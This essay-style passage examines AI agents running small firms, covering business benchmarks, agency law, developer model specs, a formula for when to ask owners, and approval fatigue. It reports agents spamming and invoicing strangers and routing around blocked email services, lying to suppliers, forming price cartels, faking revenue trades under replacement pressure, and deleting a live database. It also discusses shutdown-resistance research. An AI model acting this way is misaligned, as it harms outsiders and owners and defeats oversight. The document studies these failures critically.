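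The ranking is unreliable because each model had only five firms, so one bad idea can change an average a lot. The funeral firm accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and Gathered Portrait for more than half of Astra's. The $113 gap between Fable's and Astra's averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, although Astra's lead over Neon is clearer. The trial also ran in the first days of the Christmas season, which helps a firm selling visits or messages from Santa and may raise the price of advertising for everyone else.

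Andon Labs also left computing costs out of the results. In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, those costs came to about $400 per agent for 72 hours, nearly eight times what the agents spent from their accounts. If the MMM-Bench firms cost anything like that to run, the table greatly understates every loss. Including computing costs might widen Astra's lead, because an idle agent may use less computing, or narrow it if the model spent its idle hours deliberating about whether to act.

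### When strangers pay for a failed plan

The September agents lost $360 of their owner's money and asked strangers for $12,431, about 35 times as much. The owner had limited its own loss by giving each agent only $300, but nothing similar limited what the agents could do to other people.

An agent that counts only the firm's balance will judge such plans badly, however careful its rule for uncertainty. Under Bewley's rule, an extremely cautious agent would reject a $400 advertising test because it loses money under the most pessimistic distribution. The same agent could still send three thousand spam emails, because they cost the firm almost nothing and, as long as the agent thinks somebody might buy, sending them is better under every distribution than doing nothing.

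The remedy is to include other people's losses in the calculation. If each of the 2,797 emails took its reader 30 seconds, they took about 23 hours of strangers' time and produced no revenue. The job seekers also had to pick real replies out of their inboxes when missing one could lose them a job. A firm pays for an advertisement whether or not it works, but most of the burden of an email falls on the person who receives it.

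Some of these harms are also hard to undo. Bottleneck Labs could void an invoice before anyone paid it, but nobody can unsend an email or undo the worry caused by an unexpected $599 bill. Customers who chose to buy can suffer as well. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales, and if either order had arrived after the service, the required refund would have done little to make up for the missing programs. Neon's habit of promising things it did not have would be most dangerous in a firm like that.

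Deep uncertainty wasn't to blame for the invoices either. Nobody could say whether project owners would pay for an audit, but the agent knew they hadn't ordered one. A business owner can prevent this with ordinary software that issues no invoice without a matching order. A limit on contacting strangers should likewise cover every channel at once, because the Qwen agent paid for a second email service when the first blocked it, then turned to Stripe when the second did too. Such limits would also have worked sooner than human oversight did in the September trial, where the overseers relied on recipients' complaints to find out what the Qwen agent was doing.

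## When an agent should ask the owner

Astra asked for human help 21 times in a trial whose rules didn't allow it, while the Qwen agent billed 50 strangers without asking anyone. An owner wants an agent to ask before making some decisions and to make the rest itself. Employers want the same from the people who act for them, and courts have been deciding the resulting disputes for centuries.

### The law on human agents

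In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US case law on this relationship in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The agent doesn't need an explicit instruction for every step, so a manager hired to run a bakery may buy flour. An agent who reasonably misreads an ambiguous instruction also has authority to act on that reading.

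An agent's belief that the owner has authorized a deal is reasonable only if a sensible person in the agent's position would conclude the same. Suppose the owner of the pottery shop writes "stock up for autumn" when the shop has $1,500 in the bank. A sensible person would take that as permission for a $600 order, but not for a two-year supply contract. An agent that can't tell whether the message covers a particular deal doesn't have the belief it needs to act with authority, and should ask the owner first.

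The previous edition, from 1958, let an agent do whatever seemed reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss if something unforeseen happened and the agent had no practical way to reach the principal. Under that rule, a shop manager whose freezer failed at 3 a.m. could call a repairer, but could not replace every appliance.

Agents must stay within their authority, follow lawful instructions, and make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that are material to their work or that the principal would want to know. The duty to inform applies even when the agent needs no approval. A manager who is free to choose suppliers should still tell the owner that the main one has missed three deliveries. Telling the owner takes less of their time than asking for approval, because they don't have to reply.

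An AI model is not an agent in this legal sense. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract that no person has reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

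An owner who has privately told the agent to ask before placing large orders may still have to pay for one it placed without asking. The same is often true with human agents, under the doctrine of apparent authority. If the owner's conduct leads a supplier to reasonably believe that someone may place orders, those orders bind the owner, whatever limits the owner set in private.

### What developers tell their models

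Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* points out that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what people intend. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should handle this risk.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, so the constitution asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also asks Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, because a pause is usually most worthwhile just before one.

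Under the constitution, Claude should also treat an approval relayed by an AI agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that somebody approved, and check it before doing anything consequential. An agent following this rule in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom would have kept charging for goods until a person with authority confirmed the board's decision.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a revision that reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

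Each principle in the Spec has a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root-level principle, but a user can explicitly set aside a User-level one. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the revision moved the principle on side effects from Root to User. The model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference, since users could already grant such permission.

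For a shop, the lower level makes sense when the side effects fall on the owner, who can decide how much surprise to tolerate, but less sense when they fall on outsiders. An owner could explicitly permit a flood of sales emails, but the recipients would have no say, so other rules would have to protect them.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The model should also not treat a request made in one situation as a standing preference. An owner who approves one large candle order in December has not authorised another in January.

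The Spec says the model should ask the user when a new request conflicts with an old instruction. In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate dessert. The Spec counts both placing the order without comment and refusing it as mistakes. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little. A shop agent could ask the same question when an owner who set a $500 weekly limit requests $700 of stock.

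An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave more detail about limits. It required the agent and the user to agree on which goals the agent could pursue, what it could spend and when it had to pause. It suggested recording this in a structured form that software could enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Each agreement had to have an expiry time, when the agent would stop until the user confirmed a new agreement. Any helper agents had to work within the same limits.

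Under the 2025 version, agents were also supposed to prefer steps they could reverse themselves, and to make backups or do trial runs before taking steps they couldn't. If the user's priorities were still unclear, agents were supposed to make assumptions that would be acceptable across plausible scenarios, which is similar to making a robust plan.

The two companies' advice on asking is similar, though Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Neither document gives a figure for when a question is worth the delay. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The changed bank details are an easy case, because checking them takes a minute and a mistake could cost the whole payment.

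The documents also do not guarantee what a model will do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, but the Spec also covers matters such as tone and sensitive topics. A high overall score would therefore not show whether a model asks the shop owner before placing an expensive order.

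### A threshold for asking

A simple calculation can supply the missing figure. Suppose an agent is about to do something that is wrong with chance *q*, and that a mistake would lose the firm *L* dollars. If the agent asks, the owner would catch the mistake with chance *r*, and asking costs *c* dollars in the owner's time and in delay. Asking saves *q* × *r* × *L* on average, so the agent should ask when

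*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose the owner catches 80 percent of mistakes and each question costs $25.

| Possible loss | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|
| $40 | 78% |
| $200 | 16% |
| $500 | 6.3% |
| $2,000 | 1.6% |
| $10,000 | 0.3% |

Asking is never worth it at this price if the possible loss is below $31.25. An agent that is nearly sure an action is wrong should drop the action instead of asking.

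The value of *r* depends on what the owner knows, so it would be low for a question about the ministry's import review and high for one about the owner's priorities. If the owner would catch only one mistake in ten, the threshold for a $2,000 loss rises from 1.6 to 12.5 percent.

Owners also reject good proposals. If an owner wrongly turns down one good proposal in ten, and each would have earned $400, the threshold for asking about a possible $2,000 loss rises from 1.6 to about 4 percent. An agent can reduce both kinds of error by including its evidence in the question, as the duty to inform would require of a human agent.

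Making an action reversible reduces the need to ask. Suppose the supplier will cancel a $2,000 order for $30 within a week, and the agent or the owner would notice a mistake by then nine times out of ten. The average loss from a mistake falls to $227, so the agent needs to ask only if the chance of a mistake is above about 14 percent.

Waiting for the owner's reply can cost far more than the owner's time. In the café example, missing the bread deadline cost the café a day's sandwich profit, $78. If there is an even chance that the owner won't reply before the deadline, asking about the bread costs $25 for the owner's time plus an expected $39 in lost profit. The agent would do better to ask in the morning or agree on a standard order in advance.

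An agent rarely knows *q* exactly, but a range can be enough to decide whether to ask. Suppose its best evidence suggests that the chance of a mistake is between 0.5 and 2 percent. For a $500 loss, the threshold is 6.3 percent, which is above the whole range, so the agent should go ahead. For a $10,000 loss, the threshold is 0.3 percent, which is below the whole range, so it should ask.

For a $2,000 loss, the threshold falls inside the range, and the answer depends on the owner's attitude to ambiguity. Under the cautious maxmin rule, the agent would ask, because at 2 percent, acting without asking has an expected cost of $40, compared with $33 for asking. Under minimax regret, it would go ahead, because an unnecessary question wastes up to $17, while failing to ask wastes at most $7. Under Bewley's rule, it would continue with whatever it had been doing. The owner could settle this by choosing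 a rule, but the choice affects very little money.

A larger problem is that an agent may be confident and wrong. The café's agent presumably saw nothing doubtful in ordering eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The owner can allow for this by setting a minimum value for *q*, based on the agent's record. If six of its last 300 purchases were mistakes, the minimum could be 2 percent. With the same $25 cost and 80 percent catch rate, the agent should then ask about anything that could lose more than about $1,560, however confident it is. Ordinary software can enforce this as a spending limit.

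### What the formula leaves out

*L* should include losses to other people as well as to the firm, as the Qwen agent's invoices illustrate. But the agent would have to guess at those losses, and the owner could still approve a plan that harms strangers. The owner should ban some actions outright, such as billing people who have ordered nothing.

Legal duties also apply regardless of the amount at stake. A tax return that saves $200 may need the owner's own declaration, and a person should review a dismissal, as Andon Labs did, even if replacing the worker would be cheap. The owner's approval doesn't make an unlawful act lawful, so an agent that knows a wage is below the legal minimum should refuse to offer it and tell the owner why.

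The formula assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss. When the owner of the pottery shop has to choose between keeping the staff and keeping the savings, different owners would disagree about which loss is worse, so the agent can't fill in *L* until it knows which matters more to this one. The answer could guide every order that autumn, so the agent should compare the $25 cost of asking with what the answer could save across all those orders, rather than on one.

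### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues gave a more general reason for deferring to people in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but is unsure what that is. If *U* is the value of the action to the person, acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth zero. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, so deferring is worth

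E[max(*U*, 0)],

which is never less than the average of *U* or zero. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be positive or negative.

Suppose a shop agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a new window display would be worth $300 to the owner, and a 30 percent chance that the owner would hate it and lose $500. Ordering it without asking is worth $60 on average (0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $500). If the agent asks first, the owner approves the display only if they would like it, and the average value rises to $210. The $150 gain is 30 percent of $500, which is *q* × *L* in the asking formula when the owner catches every mistake. If the agent were certain that the owner would like the display, it would gain nothing by asking.

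The result depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner gives the wrong answer with chance *e* in either case, asking is worth 210 − 360*e*, which is better than going ahead only when *e* is below about 42 percent. If the question also costs $25, the limit falls to about 35 percent. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot that follows every order from an imperfect person can serve that person less well than one that infers their preferences from all their orders. But the second robot can do worse if it is mistaken about what the person might want.

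In the model, an agent has no further reason to defer once it has learned everything it can about the owner's wishes and is no longer uncertain about them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In routine business, an agent that stops asking is often welcome, since an owner who has approved the same bread order fifty times doesn't want to be asked again. But it is dangerous if the agent has become certain of the wrong thing. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot with errors in its model of human preferences may ignore a person's instruction to shut down.

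Owners may also have less information than their agents. Andrew Garber and colleagues (2024) extended the off-switch game to cases where each side sees only part of the situation. They found that a robot can have good reason to act without deferring even to a perfectly rational person, who may stop a good action for lack of information. For example, a shop agent might want to place a large order because it has read in a supplier's emails that the price is about to rise, while an owner who sees only the size of the order would refuse it. The agent can often solve this by explaining its reasons, but not when reading the explanation would take more of the owner's time than the decision is worth.

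The most basic objection is that the robot in the game has the same goal as the person. A language model trained to score well in sales simulations may have a different goal, and letting the owner stop a sale would then do nothing to advance it. According to 日本時事新聞, a new Root-level principle in OpenAI's revised Spec requires the model to cooperate when authorised people pause, correct or shut it down, and to accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. This approach doesn't rely on the model being uncertain, but it only covers stopping when someone intervenes. An agent also needs to know when to stop before anyone has noticed a problem, and the asking formula is more useful for that.

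### How often agents ask

The largest published field study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. They also studied Anthropic's own programming agent, Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the data, so they had Claude classify it.

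Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. An agent following the threshold would also ask more often on harder tasks if they bring more chances of a mistake. But the study did not measure whether Claude Code asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

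| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostics | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
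| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When the agent stopped, it was asking for approval only about one time in nine. Most of the other times, it needed information or a decision to continue. A third of the interruptions happened because people knew something the agent didn't, and it probably should have asked in some of those cases.

In the sample of tool calls, 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one, but mistakes in them are also harder to spot.

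Only 0.8 percent of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a shop agent that took 1,000 actions a week and asked the owner about every irreversible one would ask about eight. The real number would probably be much higher, because nearly half of the sampled actions were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and can undo each edit. A shop agent spends much of its time writing to suppliers and paying them, which is harder to undo.

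Products for small firms often require the owner's approval for certain types of action. Shopify's assistant Sidekick prepares changes to an online shop, and the merchant reviews them before they take effect. Anthropic's Claude for Small Business, released in May 2026, has the owner approve work before it sends, posts or pays for anything. A rule like this works even when the agent is overconfident, because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of *q*. But it treats a $5 payment the same as a $5,000 one unless the owner can adjust the rule.

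An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows what can happen when an agent acts without asking. In April 2026 its founder reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent had tried to fix a fault in a test environment by deleting some storage. It guessed that this would affect only the test copy, and afterwards wrote that it had not checked. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The hosting company later recovered the data.

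The agent's error was an ordinary one, because it could have read the documentation or asked, and a person who knew the system would probably have stopped it. If losing the database would have cost the company $50,000, the agent should have asked unless it was more than 99.9 percent sure. Its instructions already prohibited destructive steps that nobody had requested, but the hosting service accepted the command without confirmation.

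### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval for everything may not prevent another accident like that, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that confirming trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically.

The best evidence comes from hospitals, whose software warns doctors about possible problems with a prescription. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often correct. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of frequency more directly. In records from primary care, clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

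Users of coding agents behave similarly. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of its permission requests, though most of the requests may simply have been harmless. In the field study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent.

In the same study, experienced users still seemed to pay attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching the work. Anthropic therefore argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, and for making sure people can step in when it matters. This approach works well for code, which people can test before they release it, but less well for a shop,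 where an owner who notices a bad payment a minute later may already be too late.

Asking more questions can do harm even if the owner's time is free, because a tired owner reads less carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a month, and each has a 5 percent chance of being a mistake. A mistake would lose $2,000 on any of the ten large purchases and $40 on any of the other 190. If the agent asks only about the ten large ones, the owner reads them carefully and catches 80 percent of the mistakes, which saves $800 a month on average. If it asks about all 200, the owner skims and catches 20 percent, which saves only $276. Counting the owner's time widens the gap, since ten careful reviews at $25 each cost $250 and 200 quick ones at $3 each cost $600.

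| | Saved per month | Cost of asking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 10 large purchases | $800 | $250 | +$550 |
| Ask about all 200 | $276 | $600 | −$324 |

An agent deciding whether to send one more question should therefore count the attention it takes from the others.

A spending limit is the simplest remedy because it removes most of the small questions. It should come with a weekly or monthly total, which the newsroom agent's $80 limit lacked. The owner can also approve certain purchases in advance, such as up to $400 a week from two named bakeries until the end of June. Coding tools already use this approach. At Cursor, for example, lists of permitted commands and isolated test environments cover many of its coding agent's actions, so an automatic reviewer checks only a small share.

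Batching the remaining questions reduces their cost. Suppose that $20 of the $25 is for interrupting the owner and $5 is for reading and answering. Five separate questions cost $125, but five in one daily message cost $45, or $9 each. The threshold for a $500 loss then falls from 6.3 to about 2.3 percent, so the agent can ask about more things while taking less of the owner's time. Urgent questions can't wait for the daily message, but the agent can ask fewer of those if it plans ahead.

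An owner can easily answer "Approve order 4471?" without thinking. A better request would include the price, the supplier, what is unusual about the order, and what the agent will do if it gets no answer. That fallback should be easy to undo, such as ordering one week's stock instead of three months'. If the owner refuses a request, the agent should not keep rewording it. Mowshowitz notes that the revised Spec includes a rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would have covered the Qwen agent's switch from blocked emails to Stripe invoices.

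The owner's approval should arrive through a channel that customers and suppliers can't use, so that they can't forge it, and the payment software should check for it before releasing any money. When a supplier's bank details change, the agent should have the owner confirm them by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file, since a fraudster could have sent the email announcing the change and put their own number in it.

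Owners can measure their attention by having software plant a few wrong orders among the real requests and cancel any they approve. Airport security trains and tests its screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If the owner catches only three planted mistakes out of ten, *r* is closer to 0.3 than to 0.8. The agent should then send fewer questions until the owner is reading them again, and the software should block the largest payments until a second person has checked them.

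## Simulated firms: what the tests measure

Developers often test how an agent behaves by putting it in charge of a simulated firm, which can go bankrupt without anyone losing their savings. Most of these tests rank models by how much money the firm has at the end.

### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Andon Labs' original simulation, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It looks for wholesalers online, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on those prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses that fee for more than ten days in a row.

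Andon Labs added problems it had faced with its real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the offer once the agent is interested, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier may close, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The agent is told in its instructions that its employer will give no help and that only the year-end bank balance counts.

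The score is the average final balance, usually over five runs. The table shows some scores up to mid-November 2026, including those in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It also shows the spread where Andon Labs gives one.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
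| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |

The scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, far less than the spread of either model's results, so their order could easily be luck. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, nearly four times the best model's score, according to the research group Epoch AI. Andon Labs calculated that figure by assuming a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, not by having people play.

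### False quotes and price cartels

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examines what three models wrote to their suppliers over six runs each. All three lied. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than it had actually been paying, and that it had done so "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price.

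GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

By that definition, uncertainty can't excuse the lies. They weren't necessary for a high score either, since GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and finished ahead of all three. But the ranking doesn't penalize lying, because it counts only money. The test may also make lying easier than it would be in a real market, because language models play the suppliers. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) warn in *CEO-Bench*, their own simulation of a firm, that such suppliers can reward unrealistic promises.

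In Vending-Bench Arena, the shared-market version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and start price wars, but each gets its own score. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against the other two models and averaged $10,530, about 27 percent less than it earned alone. Each agent has to predict rivals that are also trying to predict it, so last month's sales are a weaker guide to next month's.

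Competition also gives agents a chance to collude. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A real owner could be fined or prosecuted for a cartel, so an agent that raises its balance this way may expose the owner to a loss much larger than the profit.

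### Shocks, fraud and rumours

Other simulations include more kinds of trouble. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online shops on a simulated Chinese marketplace. Storms, supply shocks and sales promotions change demand during the year, and an agent learns about a shock only as it begins. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds. Some charge inflated prices, while others send too few goods or defective ones.

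GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with an average of ¥1.43 million, though 15 of the 18 models spent a smaller share of their budgets on fraudulent suppliers. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, which happens after the bank account has been overdrawn for ten consecutive days. The marketplace holds revenue for nine days before it goes into a separate wallet, from which the agent has to withdraw it. Agents were overdrawn on 177 days in total, and on 66 of those the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall. The agent only had to withdraw the money on those 66 days, so forecasting storms or demand would not have helped.

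Larger cash reserves also went with lower earnings. Three models kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run and finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners had the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Every run used the same year, and a year with a worse shock might have reversed that order.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a wholesale export business with $80,000. Suppliers' costs and tariffs change, early signs of market events may be true or false, and selling in a country without the required approvals leads to fines. Across 15 models, 51 percent of runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average final net worth, $188,488, but a fixed strategy written by experts reached $436,195 in the same world, using only information the agents could see.

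The fines are the most telling failure, and they also came from an ordinary error. MiniMax M2.5 paid $51,750 on average, nearly two thirds of its starting capital, for trading without approvals it could have applied for. In one run it made another ordinary error, charging the same price in every country although it had noted that delivery costs differed, and it sold 98 of its 142 orders at a loss.

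A separate test of the rumours compared fixed strategies that differed only in how they treated market news. Checking the evidence before investing earned $6,600 more than believing every rumour and $23,900 more than ignoring the news. Believing every rumour therefore sacrificed fairly little money in this market, but that result depends on how many false rumours the designers included.

### Rival firms and drifting markets

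*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), built by the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, simulates two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers for 90 days. Agents run all six firms, and the model being tested runs one of the roasters. It faces a version of the choice between a cheap supplier and a reliable one, because one farm produces more cheaply but often ships late or short, and the agent isn't told which farm that is.

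Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average, with a standard deviation of $3,541. GPT-6 Astra averaged $14,369, but its earnings varied much less, with a standard deviation of $773. A simple rule-based program outearned three of the eight models, with $3,163.

The researchers then told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days. GPT-6 Astra proposed on the first day that the two rivals sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the most a consumer would pay. Each firm would record $30,000 of revenue, but neither would be richer. When another copy of Astra ran the rival, the two firms made such trades in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and refused every time. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades.

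Astra's honesty with suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 therefore did not carry over to a test with a different target and a willing partner. An owner who sets a revenue target should expect the agent to pursue revenue, even when that revenue does not benefit the firm. Under a profit target, one Astra roaster turned down real orders from both retailers to protect an overpriced kilogram of beans that it was using to inflate its accounts.

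The choice of opponents can also change which model looks best. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had six models manage a cereal manufacturer through 100 problems, first against fixed programs and then against each other. DeepSeek led against the programs, and Gemini led against the other models. The same model won in both settings on only 21 of the 100 problems, and chance alone would produce about 17 such matches if the six models were equally good. Gemini came last on 22 percent of problems in one setting and on none in the other.

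ERPBench also shows how a simulator can hide mistakes. Agents often scheduled more production than the factory could handle, and the simulator skipped those items 3,761 times. In a real factory, somebody would have had to notice the impossible schedule and decide which orders not to fill on time.

CEO-Bench covers the longest period, with the agent running a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Customers' preferences drift, competitors improve their products, and the agent never directly sees how satisfied its customers are. Chen and colleagues found that only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, even when each model was judged by its best run, and that a rule-based program beat every model. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, built up a cash reserve and then became passive. Partway through the simulation,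 it had no customers left. Its early success presumably made inaction look safe, even though the market was still changing.

| Test | What the agent cannot know at the start | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Bench | Dates of shocks, which suppliers are frauds | 5 |
| Business Arena | Demand, which rumours are true, tariff changes | 10 |
| CoffeeBench | What five other agents will do | 3 |
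| ERPBench | How rivals will price and produce | 100 problems in each setting |
| CEO-Bench | What customers want and how that will change | 3 |

The uncertainty in E-Commerce Bench is mostly ambiguity about how common fraud and storms are. CoffeeBench and CEO-Bench come closer to deep uncertainty because the agent also lacks a reliable model of how its rivals or customers will respond.

### What an average balance leaves out

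A finished simulator has fixed odds, even if the agent doesn't know them at first. In E-Commerce Bench, two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money. Five runs therefore show how much the agent's own behaviour varies, but not how it would cope with a different year. The benchmark's code is public, so the developer of a later model could train on the same calendar. A model might also learn how far to trust rumours in Business Arena, then lose money in a market with more liars.

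A model can also have a high average even when some of its runs go bankrupt. GPT-5.5 came third in E-Commerce Bench with a mean of ¥702,000, but two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million. Claude Opus 4.8 came fourth with a mean of ¥498,000 and never went bankrupt, so an owner with all their savings in one shop might well prefer it.

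Five runs are too few to measure the risk of bankruptcy. A model that goes bankrupt in 30 percent of runs has about a 17 percent chance of surviving all five. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, a tester would need 59 runs without a bankruptcy. Based on Andon Labs' figures for computing costs, 59 runs of Vending-Bench 2 would cost about $6,100 with GPT-6 Sol and $48,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

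An agent in Vending-Bench 2 starts with only $500 and could gain many thousands, so a reckless plan with a small chance of a huge profit may raise its average score. The Andon Labs leaderboard can also show a geometric mean, which gives more weight to bad runs. Final balances of $1,000 and $19,000 have an ordinary average of $10,000 but a geometric mean of about $4,360. The geometric mean suits an owner who counts gains and losses in percentages, but it leaves out what a failed firm owes to suppliers and staff.

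Simulated firms also give the agent few chances to ask for help or to hold back from a large commitment. Vending-Bench 2 rules out help, and the other five tests have no owner to consult. According to a summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions warn that payments are irreversible, but each one usually buys a batch of snacks. The agent doesn't sign leases or dismiss workers. CoffeeBench has one closer equivalent, a capacity upgrade that the roaster can buy only once and that pays off only if it buys early and can sell the extra coffee. Mistakes in other tests may be recoverable. In one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash by day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, but it recovered by selling off slow-moving goods.

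### Tests of when to ask

Most tests of agents asking for missing information involve work other than running a firm. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from bug reports and let coding agents question a simulated user. Asking improved the agents' performance by up to 74 percent over working alone. But the models had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones, so they often failed to identify when they needed to ask.

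UserBench, which Cheng Qian and colleagues published the same year, has agents plan trips for users who reveal their preferences gradually. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 percent of the preferences by asking. A shop agent could have the same difficulty learning what its owner wants.

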